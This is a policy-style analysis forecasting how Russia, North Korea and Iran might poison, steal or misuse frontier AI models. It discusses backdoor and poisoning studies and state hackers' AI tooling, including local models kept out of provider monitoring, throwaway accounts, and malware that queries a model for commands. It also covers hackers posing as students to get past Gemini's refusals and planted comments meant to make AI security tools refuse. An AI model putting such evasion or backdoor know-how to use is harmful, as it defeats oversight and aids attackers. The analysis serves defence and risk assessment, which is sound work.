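A planted falsehood can also change a model's direct answers while having little effect on a task that depends on the same fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital just 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did after the same training with true facts.

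Real misinformation produced a more worrying result. During Australia's bushfires of 2019 and 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists, when only 24 people faced charges for deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts often failed to reproduce the number but still repeated the story. They mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against one in 36 for models trained on neutral text, even though most of the questions had not mentioned arson. Propaganda usually relies on a story like this and seldom on a single figure, so the bushfire test is the better guide to what the Pravda network could do if its pages entered training data in bulk.

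But both tests used far more planted text than the network has. The bushfire posts made up 1.76% of the models' extra training, and the capitals test used 1,000 statements per fact. NewsGuard has counted 207 false claims on the network. Even if each of the 40,000 archived English pages carried one, that would be about 190 pages per claim, and most pages probably carry none. After instruction tuning, the effect on a leading model's English answers is probably too small to notice, except on subjects that nobody else writes about.

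### The 250-document experiment

DFRLab and others often support their warnings with an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its result is narrower than the claim it seems to support, that 250 web pages can corrupt any model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a short made-up tag, then several hundred random word fragments.

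The models learned to write gibberish whenever the tag appeared in a prompt, and to write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

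It is much harder to install propaganda this way, mainly because a claim about Ukraine's president has to compete with a vast number of other pages about him, whereas the tag appears only in the poisoned documents.

The comment experiment complicates this a little, because it suggests that the amount of planted text can matter more than its share for opinions too. Going by Graf and colleagues' recipe, their 65-million-parameter model read about 260,000 tokens (word fragments) of slanted text, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. Their 709-million-parameter model read about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, although it had also read eleven times as much clean text. However, both models began with almost no preference between the two companies, so there was little existing preference to overcome. Instruction tuning then cut the shift to 5.5 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the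 larger.

A backdoor of this kind is also no use for persuading ordinary users, who would never type the made-up tag that triggers it. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas Anthropic points out that real attackers have mainly struggled to get text into the data at all. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related test, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and this behaviour weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

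### Would a state plant a trigger?

No one has publicly confirmed that any government has planted a backdoor in a commercial AI model through its training data. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, because a working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and failed attempts leave almost no trace.

A backdoor would suit sabotage or spying better than propaganda. Anthropic suggests that someone could put a trigger on websites so that models output gibberish when they read the page. An intelligence service would gain far more from a coding tool that wrote insecure software whenever it saw a certain phrase. But earlier research found such complex behaviour harder to install than gibberish, and a service that wanted access to a company's software has easier methods, such as the tampered software update used in the SolarWinds attack.

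The Pravda network would be a poor way to plant a backdoor because its sites are on sanctions lists, which makes them easy to filter out. Comments on other people's websites would be harder to remove. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The network published 3.6 million articles in a year, so volume would not stop Russia. The attacker would have more trouble finding out whether the attack had worked, because the developer doesn't publish its data or filters and the model might not come out for a year.

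A better way to poison a model is through the people who write the examples for its later training. Souly and colleagues further trained an open-weight model on data that included poisoned examples, and it learned to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. North Korea's remote workers are unlikely to try this, because writing training examples pays too little for them.

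The network's present work is easier and safer for Russia than any attack involving a trigger. It needs no break-in or insider, and the only known punishment, EU sanctions, has not reduced its output. Russia will almost certainly keep planting pages for chatbots to find, and it will benefit more as more people get their news from chatbots and more publishers block crawlers.

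## Kimsuky's AI tools and the use of stolen models

The Pravda network tries to change the answers that other people's chatbots give, but state hackers also use AI models in their own work. On 10 August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up software to run language models on its own machines. Kimsuky belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, as do the hackers who rob cryptocurrency exchanges, but is better known for spying on diplomats and researchers. It was working with models that anyone can download, but its setup is still a useful guide to what a North Korean spy would do with a stolen model, and to whether Kimsuky would need one.

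### What Genians found

Kimsuky sends its targets files that look like documents but install malware. Genians spent months studying the servers that control the infected computers and found that Kimsuky's operators also did their own work on those servers. The logs recorded programs the operators had installed, web pages they had saved and some of what they typed.

The operators had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that can run a language model without an AI company's servers. Ollama creates key files the first time it runs, and Genians found those files, so someone had at least started it. Reuters' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) lists automating attacks, analysing stolen material and making phishing more convincing as possible uses.

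GPT4All can also search a folder of the user's own documents and pass the relevant passages to the model with each question, which is called retrieval. Genians found the database that GPT4All creates when someone sets up this feature, and concluded that Kimsuky had tried to connect documents it held to a model. A group that steals documents would probably load stolen ones, but testing the feature on a few software manuals would have created the same database.

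Document search would help spies, who have long been able to copy files faster than they can read them. An analyst could ask which of 10,000 stolen emails mention a particular negotiation and get a list within minutes. Kimsuky had also collected Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, and a Korean guide to transcribing recordings, which would let analysts search stolen recordings of calls and meetings in the same way.

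The operators still seem to have been learning. They had saved beginners' guides to machine learning from Korean blogs and downloaded software components for adding AI agents to their own programs. Genians found no training data or retrained models, and judged that Kimsuky was learning to fit existing models into its tools. That may overstate the group's effort, because several of the traces sit under a Windows account called Administrator and could be the work of one or two curious officers. Genians also sells software that detects Kimsuky's attacks, which gives it a reason to present the group as formidable.

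The operators still used ChatGPT. One typed a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. In another message, an operator asked for a thorough search of some data for wallet passwords and Gmail logins, and added "Please do not do it haphazardly." It read like a chatbot prompt, but Genians could not confirm that the operator sent it to one. Some of the Korean messages used North Korean spellings, which is part of the evidence for who wrote them.

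### Why a spy would want a private model

An AI company can monitor what its customers type, which can expose hackers' operations. In 2025 the Iranian state group MuddyWater asked Google's Gemini for help with a program for controlling infected computers. The program contained the group's server address and encryption key, and Google used this mistake to disrupt the campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). When Gemini refused some of the group's requests, the hackers claimed to be students finishing a university project.

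Hackers who run a model on their own machines avoid these problems, because no AI company sees their questions and they can train away the refusals. But they still have to secure those machines, which Kimsuky did badly. Genians learned about Kimsuky's models from logs on the group's own servers.

The other drawback is quality. Programs such as GPT4All are meant for ordinary computers, which can hold only small models. At one byte per parameter (weight), a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card, but a model with a trillion parameters needs 125 times as much. This may be why Kimsuky's operators still took technical questions to ChatGPT. They could keep stolen documents away from OpenAI and use its better model for questions that revealed less.

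### Accounts under false names, and other people's accounts

The simplest way to use a leading model is to open an account under a false name. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that produced fake job applications in the manner of North Korea's remote workers, though OpenAI could not establish where the users were. A more careful Russian-speaking group used each ChatGPT account for a single improvement to its malware and then abandoned the account, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors*. OpenAI could see each request but had to work out that they came from the same people.

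OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hackers may also use different models at different stages of an operation. When the models belong to different companies, each company sees only part of the operation.

There is now a market for this kind of access. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes free tools that automatically register premium accounts and immediately cancel them, and others that pool many accounts behind a single connection. Someone who runs a pool can resell access to it, which makes it hard for the AI company to tell users apart. The state hackers Google caught with these tools were Chinese, but the tools are public, so North Korean, Iranian and Russian groups could use them too.

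Other sellers use real customers' accounts. In 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and resold that access. One of the people Microsoft named was in Iran. The network was a criminal business, not an Iranian spying operation, but a spy could buy from the same kind of seller. More stolen credentials are probably in circulation now. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting software to several AI services. Google warned that this could have exposed many customers' access keys.

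In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), was using new malware in Ukraine that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. Malware normally contains its commands, so antivirus software can look for them. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator, and while the victim was using it, it had a language model write commands for collecting documents and system information, then ran whatever the model returned. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a free open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached it through the hosting site Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

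This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model during a real operation. Using Hugging Face was an odd choice, since the company could see the requests and cancel the tokens. The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters and would fit on a single H100 chip, so the GRU could easily have run it on its own server. Perhaps the hackers thought traffic to a well-known site would look innocent.

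| Route | Quality of model | Can a provider watch? | Can a provider cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false name | Best models on public sale | Yes | Yes, once it spots the account |
| Resold or hijacked account | Best models on public sale | Yes, but it may see another customer's name | Yes, one account at a time |
| Open-weight model on a hosting site | Some months behind | Yes | Yes |
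| Open-weight model on own machines | Some months behind, or worse on small machines | No | No |
| Stolen weights on own machines | As good as the model taken, even if unreleased | No | No |

### What the models did for each state's operators

North Korean groups use AI for theft and for research into software flaws. A group that Google calls UNC1069 used Gemini to study cryptocurrency and find where wallet programs keep their data. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group, UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters. UNC2970 used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at large security and defence companies, and the same method would work against an AI company.

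APT45, a North Korean group, is the most relevant to weight theft. Google saw it send thousands of repetitive prompts that analysed known software flaws and checked whether attack code for them worked. Google thinks that building such a collection of attack code would be impractical without AI. An AI company can notice thousands of similar prompts, so a group like APT45 would benefit from a private model.

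It is unclear whether AI helped North Korea rob Binance. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites security experts who think the hackers may have used it to research targets and trick employees. Nobody has confirmed this, and Segal's view that no step required an AI model fits the published account at least as well.

Iran's APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it for a persona the target would want to talk to. It also used Gemini to translate messages, fix errors in its tools and research ways to attack software. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a more alarming case, in which an Iran-linked operation used Anthropic's model to help target American naval forces.

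Russian hackers have gone furthest in letting AI run parts of an operation. *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that a Russian state group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, built automated workflows that chose and registered web addresses, set up the servers behind them, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. This is probably the campaign against Ukraine that *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) attributes to suspected Russian spies.

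Other Russian uses are cruder. Google linked two pieces of malware used in Ukraine to suspected Russian groups, which had padded the malware with harmless AI-written code to hide the harmful part. One program checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In the other, the AI had left comments explaining that certain sections did nothing. Russian propagandists use AI as well. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes as a content farm.

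In February Google said that no state group had gained a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. That judgement was harder to defend by the autumn. Anthropic's September report found AI systems carrying out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft in several cases, while people mostly chose the targets and read the results. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human involvement. Attackers can still use patched flaws because many organisations are slow to install the fixes, and an attack that takes minutes to prepare gives them less time to do so.

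Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models. They have an interest in showing that they catch abusers, and perhaps in making their models look powerful. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) offers some independent support, because the security company also saw Russian and North Korean groups using commercial AI in the first half of the year. The larger problem is that an AI company can report only on people who used its own service and got caught. It would not have seen Kimsuky's local models, and it would not see a stolen model either.

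### The case against stealing what is nearly free

These operations give a strong reason to doubt that any of the three states would bother to steal weights. Chinese developers publish very good models for anyone to download, and Chinese models are only about six months behind the American leaders. A hacker can run one of them in private without breaking into anything. A stolen model would give the thieves a lead of about six months, which would shrink from the day they copied it. If the break-in took five months, as the Binance operation did, they would spend nearly as long getting the model as using it before Chinese models caught up.

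The hackers' own choices support this objection. APT28 picked a fairly small open-weight model for PROMPTSTEAL. Most of the work that Google and Anthropic describe, such as translating emails and fixing scripts, does not need the best model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The spies and criminals used less capable versions of Claude.

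Another alternative to stealing a model's weights is to copy its abilities through ordinary access. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Google stopped one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google argues that hackers who once had to break into a company to get its technology can now try to clone parts of a model as paying customers.

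North Korea and Iran have little computing power for training, so distillation suits them less than it suits a Chinese company. But they may still benefit if Chinese developers improve their models this way and publish the weights, because North Korean hackers can then download part of the stolen ability for free.

Google also said that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. This is evidence that weight theft was at least uncommon. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, because Google is well placed to detect attacks on its own model, than for other developers' models or for thieves skilful enough to go unnoticed.

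### Where a few months matter

The best reply is that a hacker with a better model may find software flaws that the defender cannot see. When both have the same free model, the defender can use it to find and fix the same flaws. A six-month lead matters little for translating emails, but it is a long time to be the only attacker who can find a particular kind of flaw. The flaws could also remain useful after the model has lost its lead, because a flaw stays useful until somebody else discovers it.

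The models that are best at this are not on open sale. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because it feared misuse, then gave limited access so that defenders could fix old flaws first, according to Fortune's account quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. A hacker could not sign up with a false name and a credit card. Stealing the weights would be one of the few ways to get such a model, and the thief could then use it without monitoring or refusals.

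But a hacker can run a Chinese open-weight model that way too, so theft is worthwhile only if the restricted model finds many flaws that the free one misses. Anthropic evidently thought Mythos was unusually dangerous, since it held back a product that it could have sold. A company might be overcautious or enjoy the publicity, but delaying a flagship product loses sales, so publicity is an unlikely motive.

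There is also evidence that lesser models are good enough. In May Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing servers, though it did not think they had used Gemini. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google said leading models are good at spotting this kind of mistake, where a program runs correctly but trusts something it shouldn't. If criminals can already do this with a model they bought or downloaded, a state service may not need a stolen one.

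Defenders with early access to a restricted model fix the flaws it finds, so if a thief stole it six months later, many of those flaws would already be gone. The thief would gain most by copying the weights before the developer gave defenders access. That would require already having access to the developer's systems, which fits the SVR's habits better than Kimsuky's.

Free models are good enough for ordinary spying, robbery and propaganda, so stealing weights for those purposes would be a poor use of good hackers. A service that hunts for unknown software flaws has more reason to steal a model, and such a theft is plausible. Russia's intelligence services and North Korea's APT45 are the most likely to want a model for that purpose. Iran's known uses of AI give it much less reason to steal one, unless its war planners wanted a model's help with targeting without an American company monitoring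 their use.

### The price of running a stolen model

Suppose North Korean hackers copied a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte. A model runs quickly only if its weights sit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory.

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 12.5, so the weights need 13 chips.

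The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Servers commonly hold eight H100s each, so two servers would give the hackers 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes, leaving 280 gigabytes for working memory. One server would be enough if they stored each parameter in half a byte, which would cut the weights to 500 gigabytes but make the model's output somewhat worse. The two servers would draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling. That is about as much as ten electric kettles, and too little for anyone to find the hackers by looking for a large electricity bill.

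Stargate UAE's first phase costs $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30,000 per kilowatt. If that covers the chips as well as the buildings, a rough price for 22.4 kilowatts of computing is $670,000. MWS Cloud's estimate for deploying a leading model in Russia is also below a million dollars, although it assumes a legitimate buyer.

North Korea could afford the two servers even if smugglers charged ten times as much. They would then cost $6.7 million, or about 0.2% of the Binance coins that no issuer could freeze. At their 2025 rate of theft, North Korean hackers would steal that much in little more than a day. Serving hundreds of operators at once or running agents around the clock would cost more, but the hackers could start with two servers and add more.

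Export controls make the chips harder to get, but running a stolen model would take very few. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took about 41,000 times that many into China through 2025. North Korea could keep the servers in China or Russia, where its remote workers already live. A front company could also rent chips from a cloud provider, but the provider could then find the stolen model or shut it down. Russia would have the least trouble, because Yandex and Sberbank already own Nvidia chips.

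The remaining barrier is skill. A desktop program such as GPT4All does nearly everything for the user, but a trillion-parameter model has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange results. Open-source software handles this for published models, but a stolen model may have an unusual architecture that the software does not support, and it comes without documentation. Hackers who took only the weights might spend weeks or months getting them to work. They could avoid much of that work by also copying the developer's own software for running the model, which is far smaller than the weights.

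Kimsuky's beginners' guides suggest that its operators could not use a stolen model today. But Kimsuky is only one group, and North Korea has stronger programmers among the people who robbed Binance. Kimsuky's operators could also get help from the models they already use. Genians found that they had installed Cursor, an AI coding tool, and were using it to test their malware.

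## What the cases have in common and how far they predict

The seven cases run from 2012 to 2026. The table has eight rows because Iran was behind Shamoon and Russia was behind NotPetya.

| State | Case | Motive | Trigger | Way in | Proxies or denial | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Binance theft | Money | None | Fake recruiter | Denied it | About $2.9 billion frozen |
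| North Korea | Remote workers | Wages | None | Stolen identities | American helpers | Helpers jailed, most programmers free |
| North Korea | Kimsuky's AI tools | Faster spying | None known | Free software | None needed | None known |
| Russia | SolarWinds and Microsoft | Intelligence | None | Tampered update; weak password | Secrecy, no false name | Sanctions and ten expulsions after SolarWinds |
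| Russia | NotPetya | Damage to Ukraine | Continuing conflict, no single event | Tampered update | Posed as a ransom demand | Sanctions, six officers charged |
| Russia | Pravda network | Influence | Invasion of Ukraine | Public web pages | Posed as local news | EU sanctions |
| Iran | Shamoon | Retaliation | Sabotage and sanctions | Probably phishing | Invented activists | None in public |
| Iran | Strikes on Amazon | Retaliation and economic pressure | American and Israeli attack | Drones and missiles | Claimed them openly | American strike on an Iranian data centre |

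### What each state repeats

Each state has mostly kept doing what worked. North Korean hackers robbed one cryptocurrency company after another before they reached Binance, and each theft brought in money quickly. Russia values access and influence. The SVR moved on from SolarWinds to Microsoft, and the Pravda network kept publishing after the EU sanctioned it.

Iran retaliates against countries that attack it and also against some that do not. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* mentions a destructive Iranian cyberattack on Albania, which had hosted a conference with an Iranian opposition group, the MEK. Albania banned Iranian diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

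Most of the break-ins went through an employee or a supplier. The clearest exception is Microsoft, where the hackers got in through a weak password on a forgotten account. North Korean hackers now use employees to reach suppliers. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), which covers April to September, describes a group called DeceptiveDevelopment that used to rely on fake job interviews and now steals developers' credentials to insert malicious code into other people's software. This supports the forecast that North Korea would attack an AI developer mainly to reach the developer's customers.

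Besides money, North Korea steals technology for its own use. ESET saw the North Korean hackers known as Lazarus return to attacking drone companies with fake job offers, probably to learn how to build better drones. The comparison with AI is imperfect because North Korea can build drones but can't train a frontier model. Still, the attacks show that the same hackers will collect technology when their superiors want it.

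No punishment in the table stopped a state's cyber operations. That is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the table can't include operations that governments cancelled for fear of punishment. But the punishments were mostly small compared with what the states gained, and they did little harm to the people who gave the orders.

### Spying is constant, and destruction follows a crisis

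The robberies, frauds and spying had no trigger. North Korea needs money every month and the SVR always wants to read other governments' email, so an AI company should expect thieves at any time. The destructive attacks all came during a conflict.

States have openly attacked data centres only during wars. Iran, Ukraine and the United States all struck data centres in 2026 while they were at war. Russia did so in 2022, when it combined wipers (malware that destroys data) with cruise missiles against Ukrainian data centres, according to *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Egypt Independent was therefore wrong to call physical attacks on data centres new to 2026. In peacetime the same governments have used deniable methods, such as wipers under false names and hired arsonists.

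So a forecast for an AI company has to start with whether its home country, or the country where it builds, is likely to be at war with one of the three states. If war breaks out, enemies that had acted against the company covertly will probably do so openly, and its data centres may become targets within days, as Amazon's sites in the UAE did.

War doesn't necessarily bring more dangerous hacking. ESET reports that established Iranian groups were less active in the six months to March, most likely because their own government's internet restrictions hindered them. Iran did its worst damage to Amazon with drones and missiles, during that period and afterwards.

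### The cyberwar that forecasters expected in Ukraine

Forecasts made before an event are a better test of a pattern than cases whose outcomes are already known, and analysts made many before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many expected Russian hackers to cripple Ukraine's government and power supply in the first days. Jason Healey, who also criticised Maschmeyer's trilemma, thought that another operation like SolarWinds might shock the United States into backing down. Keir Giles of the British think tank Chatham House doubted that Russia would need to send tanks, since missile strikes or a destructive cyberattack could force concessions more easily.

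Hours before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian malware disrupted the Viasat satellite network, cutting off more than 30,000 internet connections across Europe, including those of 5,000 wind turbines. But Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the attack had no significant effect in Ukraine, and no worse cyberattack followed.

CSIS compared 47 Russian operations between November 2021 and May 2022 with those recorded from 2000 to 2020. The number of intrusions rose by 75%, but their average severity fell. The choice of targets hardly changed. Private organisations made up 59.6% of targets, up from 57%, and the armed forces 8.5%, down from 11%. The low military share is surprising, given that Russia was invading Ukraine. Ukraine made no concessions because of the attacks.

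Experts still disagree about how to describe Russia's cyber campaign in Ukraine. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, quotes some who called it the world's first full-scale cyberwar and others who thought the attacks had "fallen flat". Both descriptions can be accurate, because there were a great many attacks and they achieved little.

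Researchers who had counted earlier attacks were less surprised. Eleven days into the war, Lonergan, Valeriano and Jensen (2022), in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why*, wrote that academic research already explained the missing cyber campaign. Some of these researchers had made similar points before the war. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, complained that exaggerated claims based on a few observations were crowding out moderate ones. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov had studied attacks that knocked websites offline in Syria in 2013 and eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to the German research institute SWP, they found that hacking and conventional attacks were often poorly timed with each other.

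The forecasts failed partly because they did not account for Russia's record. It had hacked its neighbours for years and had almost never gained a political concession that way.

### Why the effects were small, and whether an AI company could count on that

The explanations for Russia's poor results matter because only some of them would protect an AI company.

Wilde (2022) argues in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that Russia's secretive and poorly executed invasion kept its hackers from doing their best in the opening days. Google, quoted by Chatham House, concluded that Russia wasted access its hackers had gained months in advance because it expected a short war. An operation against an AI company wouldn't have these planning problems, because the SVR could take as long as it liked.

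Ukraine was also ready, with eight years of Russian attacks to learn from and help from Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* considers Ukraine's better-than-expected defences the main reason Russia's cyberattacks had limited effect. AI developers are rich and employ good security staff, but they have had much less practice against Russia than Ukraine had by 2022.

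OpenAI and Anthropic may not be ready for state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, and the companies may have improved their security since the reviews. If the ratings are right, North Korea, Iran and Russia all have groups skilled enough to get in, and the main protection is that stealing weights may not be worth the effort to them.

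Russia may also have held back. CSIS suggests that it could destroy Ukrainian infrastructure with cruise missiles and save its best malware for a war with the West. In that case, a calm record would be a poor guide to what Russia could do to an American company in such a war. Public evidence isn't enough to test this, though a government losing thousands of soldiers had strong reasons to use whatever it had.

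Wilde's other explanation applies best to frontier AI. Russia's most skilled hackers work for agencies designed for intelligence and subversion rather than for supporting an army in battle. They would be better suited to reading an AI laboratory's messages than to destroying its computers.

### What the datasets can show

Many of these arguments rely on the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID), which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen, Ryan Maness and colleagues compiled. Version 2.0 lists 433 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Spying makes up 61% of them, minor disruption 28%, and attempts to destroy or damage something 10.7%. Only 2.8% won a concession from the victim.

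The earlier version had 266 operations, of which 4.5%, or about 12, won a concession. The later version has about the same number of concessions, so almost none of the 167 operations that the researchers added won one. A state that attacked an AI company to force a change of policy would therefore probably fail. That won't discourage North Korean thieves or Russian spies, who don't need the victim to give in.

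The dataset probably overstates how common destruction is. Investigators are least likely to notice spies who copy files, but CSIS assumes that the published operations are representative of the hidden ones. If investigators detected nine in ten noisy attacks and two in ten quiet ones, the invented rates used earlier, the 433 recorded operations would represent about 1,500 real ones, and the share meant to cause damage would fall from 10.7% to about 3%. Any realistic rates would also lower the share.

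The severity scores can mislead in the other direction. They measure how far the hackers got and what they tried to break, so they are a poor guide to cost. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and no incident in DCID scores above 6. No Russian attack on Ukraine before 2021 scored more than 5, and those attacks presumably include NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. A few very large events, such as NotPetya and the Binance theft, account for much of the losses. A forecast based on averages would work well for an ordinary year but underestimate the losses in a year with an event of that size.

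Newer collections are larger. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) has 2,889 incidents up to May 2024, nearly seven times as many as DCID, partly because DCID leaves out criminals and counts a campaign of many attacks once. Riedel and Runge (2025) compared public datasets for use in forecasting and chose EuRepoC as the most suitable for politically motivated attacks on states. Security companies publish more recent counts. The South Korean company S2W recorded 147 attacks by North Korean, Chinese and Russian state hackers in the second half of 2025 and 7.5% more, or about 158, in the first half of 2026 (Park, 2026, *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%*).

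None of these figures gives the chance of an attack on a frontier AI company. Hardly any such companies existed for most of the period DCID covers, and a count of hacking incidents leaves out drone attacks. The datasets are most useful for checking forecasts made by other means. Anyone who predicts that one of these states will destroy an American developer by hacking should explain why that operation would be so unlike the hundreds before it.

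### Motives last longer than methods

In February 2016, North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false transfer orders. Cryptocurrency exchanges then became richer and easier to rob, and the hackers moved to them. A 2016 forecast that North Korea would steal money wherever it was easiest would have held up for the next ten years, while a forecast that it would rob banks would have gone out of date within a few.

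After Shamoon, an analyst could reasonably have predicted that Iran would answer an American attack by hurting a large company in the Gulf. Iran did so in 2026, but it attacked Amazon with drones. The analyst would probably have expected a wiper, which requires different defences.

Motives can change too. In 2014 Lazarus reportedly wiped the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong-un. Gen Digital's *Alliances of convenience* (2025) describes how the group then turned from spying and destruction to theft. A forecast based on the Sony attack would have missed that change and predicted more revenge on American companies. MITRE's *Lazarus Group* notes that North Korea forms and reorganises its hacking units as national priorities shift. Money has now been a motive for about a decade, so it is fairly safe to assume it will remain one for the next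 two years, but much less safe to assume so for the next ten.

AI may be changing hackers' methods faster than before. Anthropic found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over everyone else (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). ESET, however, found no substantial change in the past six months, although it saw state groups use AI to write malware and build decoy websites. It still saw people typing commands by hand, but it can't tell how much of some operations is automated. If Anthropic is closer to the truth, Iran's weaker groups would benefit more than the SVR, and the record would be a worse guide to what they can do.

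### The likely routes for each state

The next table ranks four actions against frontier AI by how likely each state is to try them seriously in the next two years. Theft means taking weights or research. Using a stolen model means running its weights, whoever took them. The confidence column refers to each action's place in the ranking. An observation marked "up" or "down" in the last column should move the action in that direction.

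| State | Route, most likely first | Confidence | Evidence for it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1. Poisoning | High | Pravda network | The network closes (down) |
| Russia | 2. Theft | Medium | SolarWinds, Microsoft, vaccine research | Proof that the SVR took an AI company's research (up) |
| Russia | 3. Sabotage | Low | Hired arsonists, NotPetya | Arson at a European data centre (up) |
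| Russia | 4. Using a stolen model | Low | Has chips and expert hackers | Attacks through many flaws that public models miss (up) |
| North Korea | 1. Theft | Medium | Binance method, drone companies | A government pays for weights (up) |
| North Korea | 2. Using a stolen model | Low | Kimsuky's private models | China stops publishing weights (up) |
| North Korea | 3. Sabotage | Medium | Little since Sony | A new wiper attack on a Western company (up) |
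| North Korea | 4. Poisoning | Medium | No known campaign | A covert network of North Korean news sites (up) |
| Iran | 1. Sabotage | High in war, medium in peace | Shamoon, Stryker, Amazon | A peace that lasts a year (down) |
| Iran | 2. Theft | Low | Long record of spying | Iranian spies caught copying AI research (up) |
| Iran | 3. Poisoning | Low | Front personas, state media | A covert network of Iranian news sites (up) |
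| Iran | 4. Using a stolen model | Low | Has used AI to help target ships | Iran runs a restricted American model (up) |

Poisoning comes first for Russia because Russia is already trying it, but theft would do an AI company more harm. ESET found that a Russia-aligned group had also used planted text in its malware, hiding a request for nuclear weapon instructions in a comment. The group apparently hoped that AI security tools would refuse to read any further. This technique targets a model's input and needs no access to its training.

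Theft ranks first for North Korea mainly because the other routes are so weak. Given the drone thefts, hackers who broke into an AI developer to reach its customers would be more likely to copy any research they came across as well. Trend Micro's *2025 APT Report* calls North Korea an "asymmetric saboteur", but the label is misleading because the activity it describes is automated cybercrime to pay for missiles.

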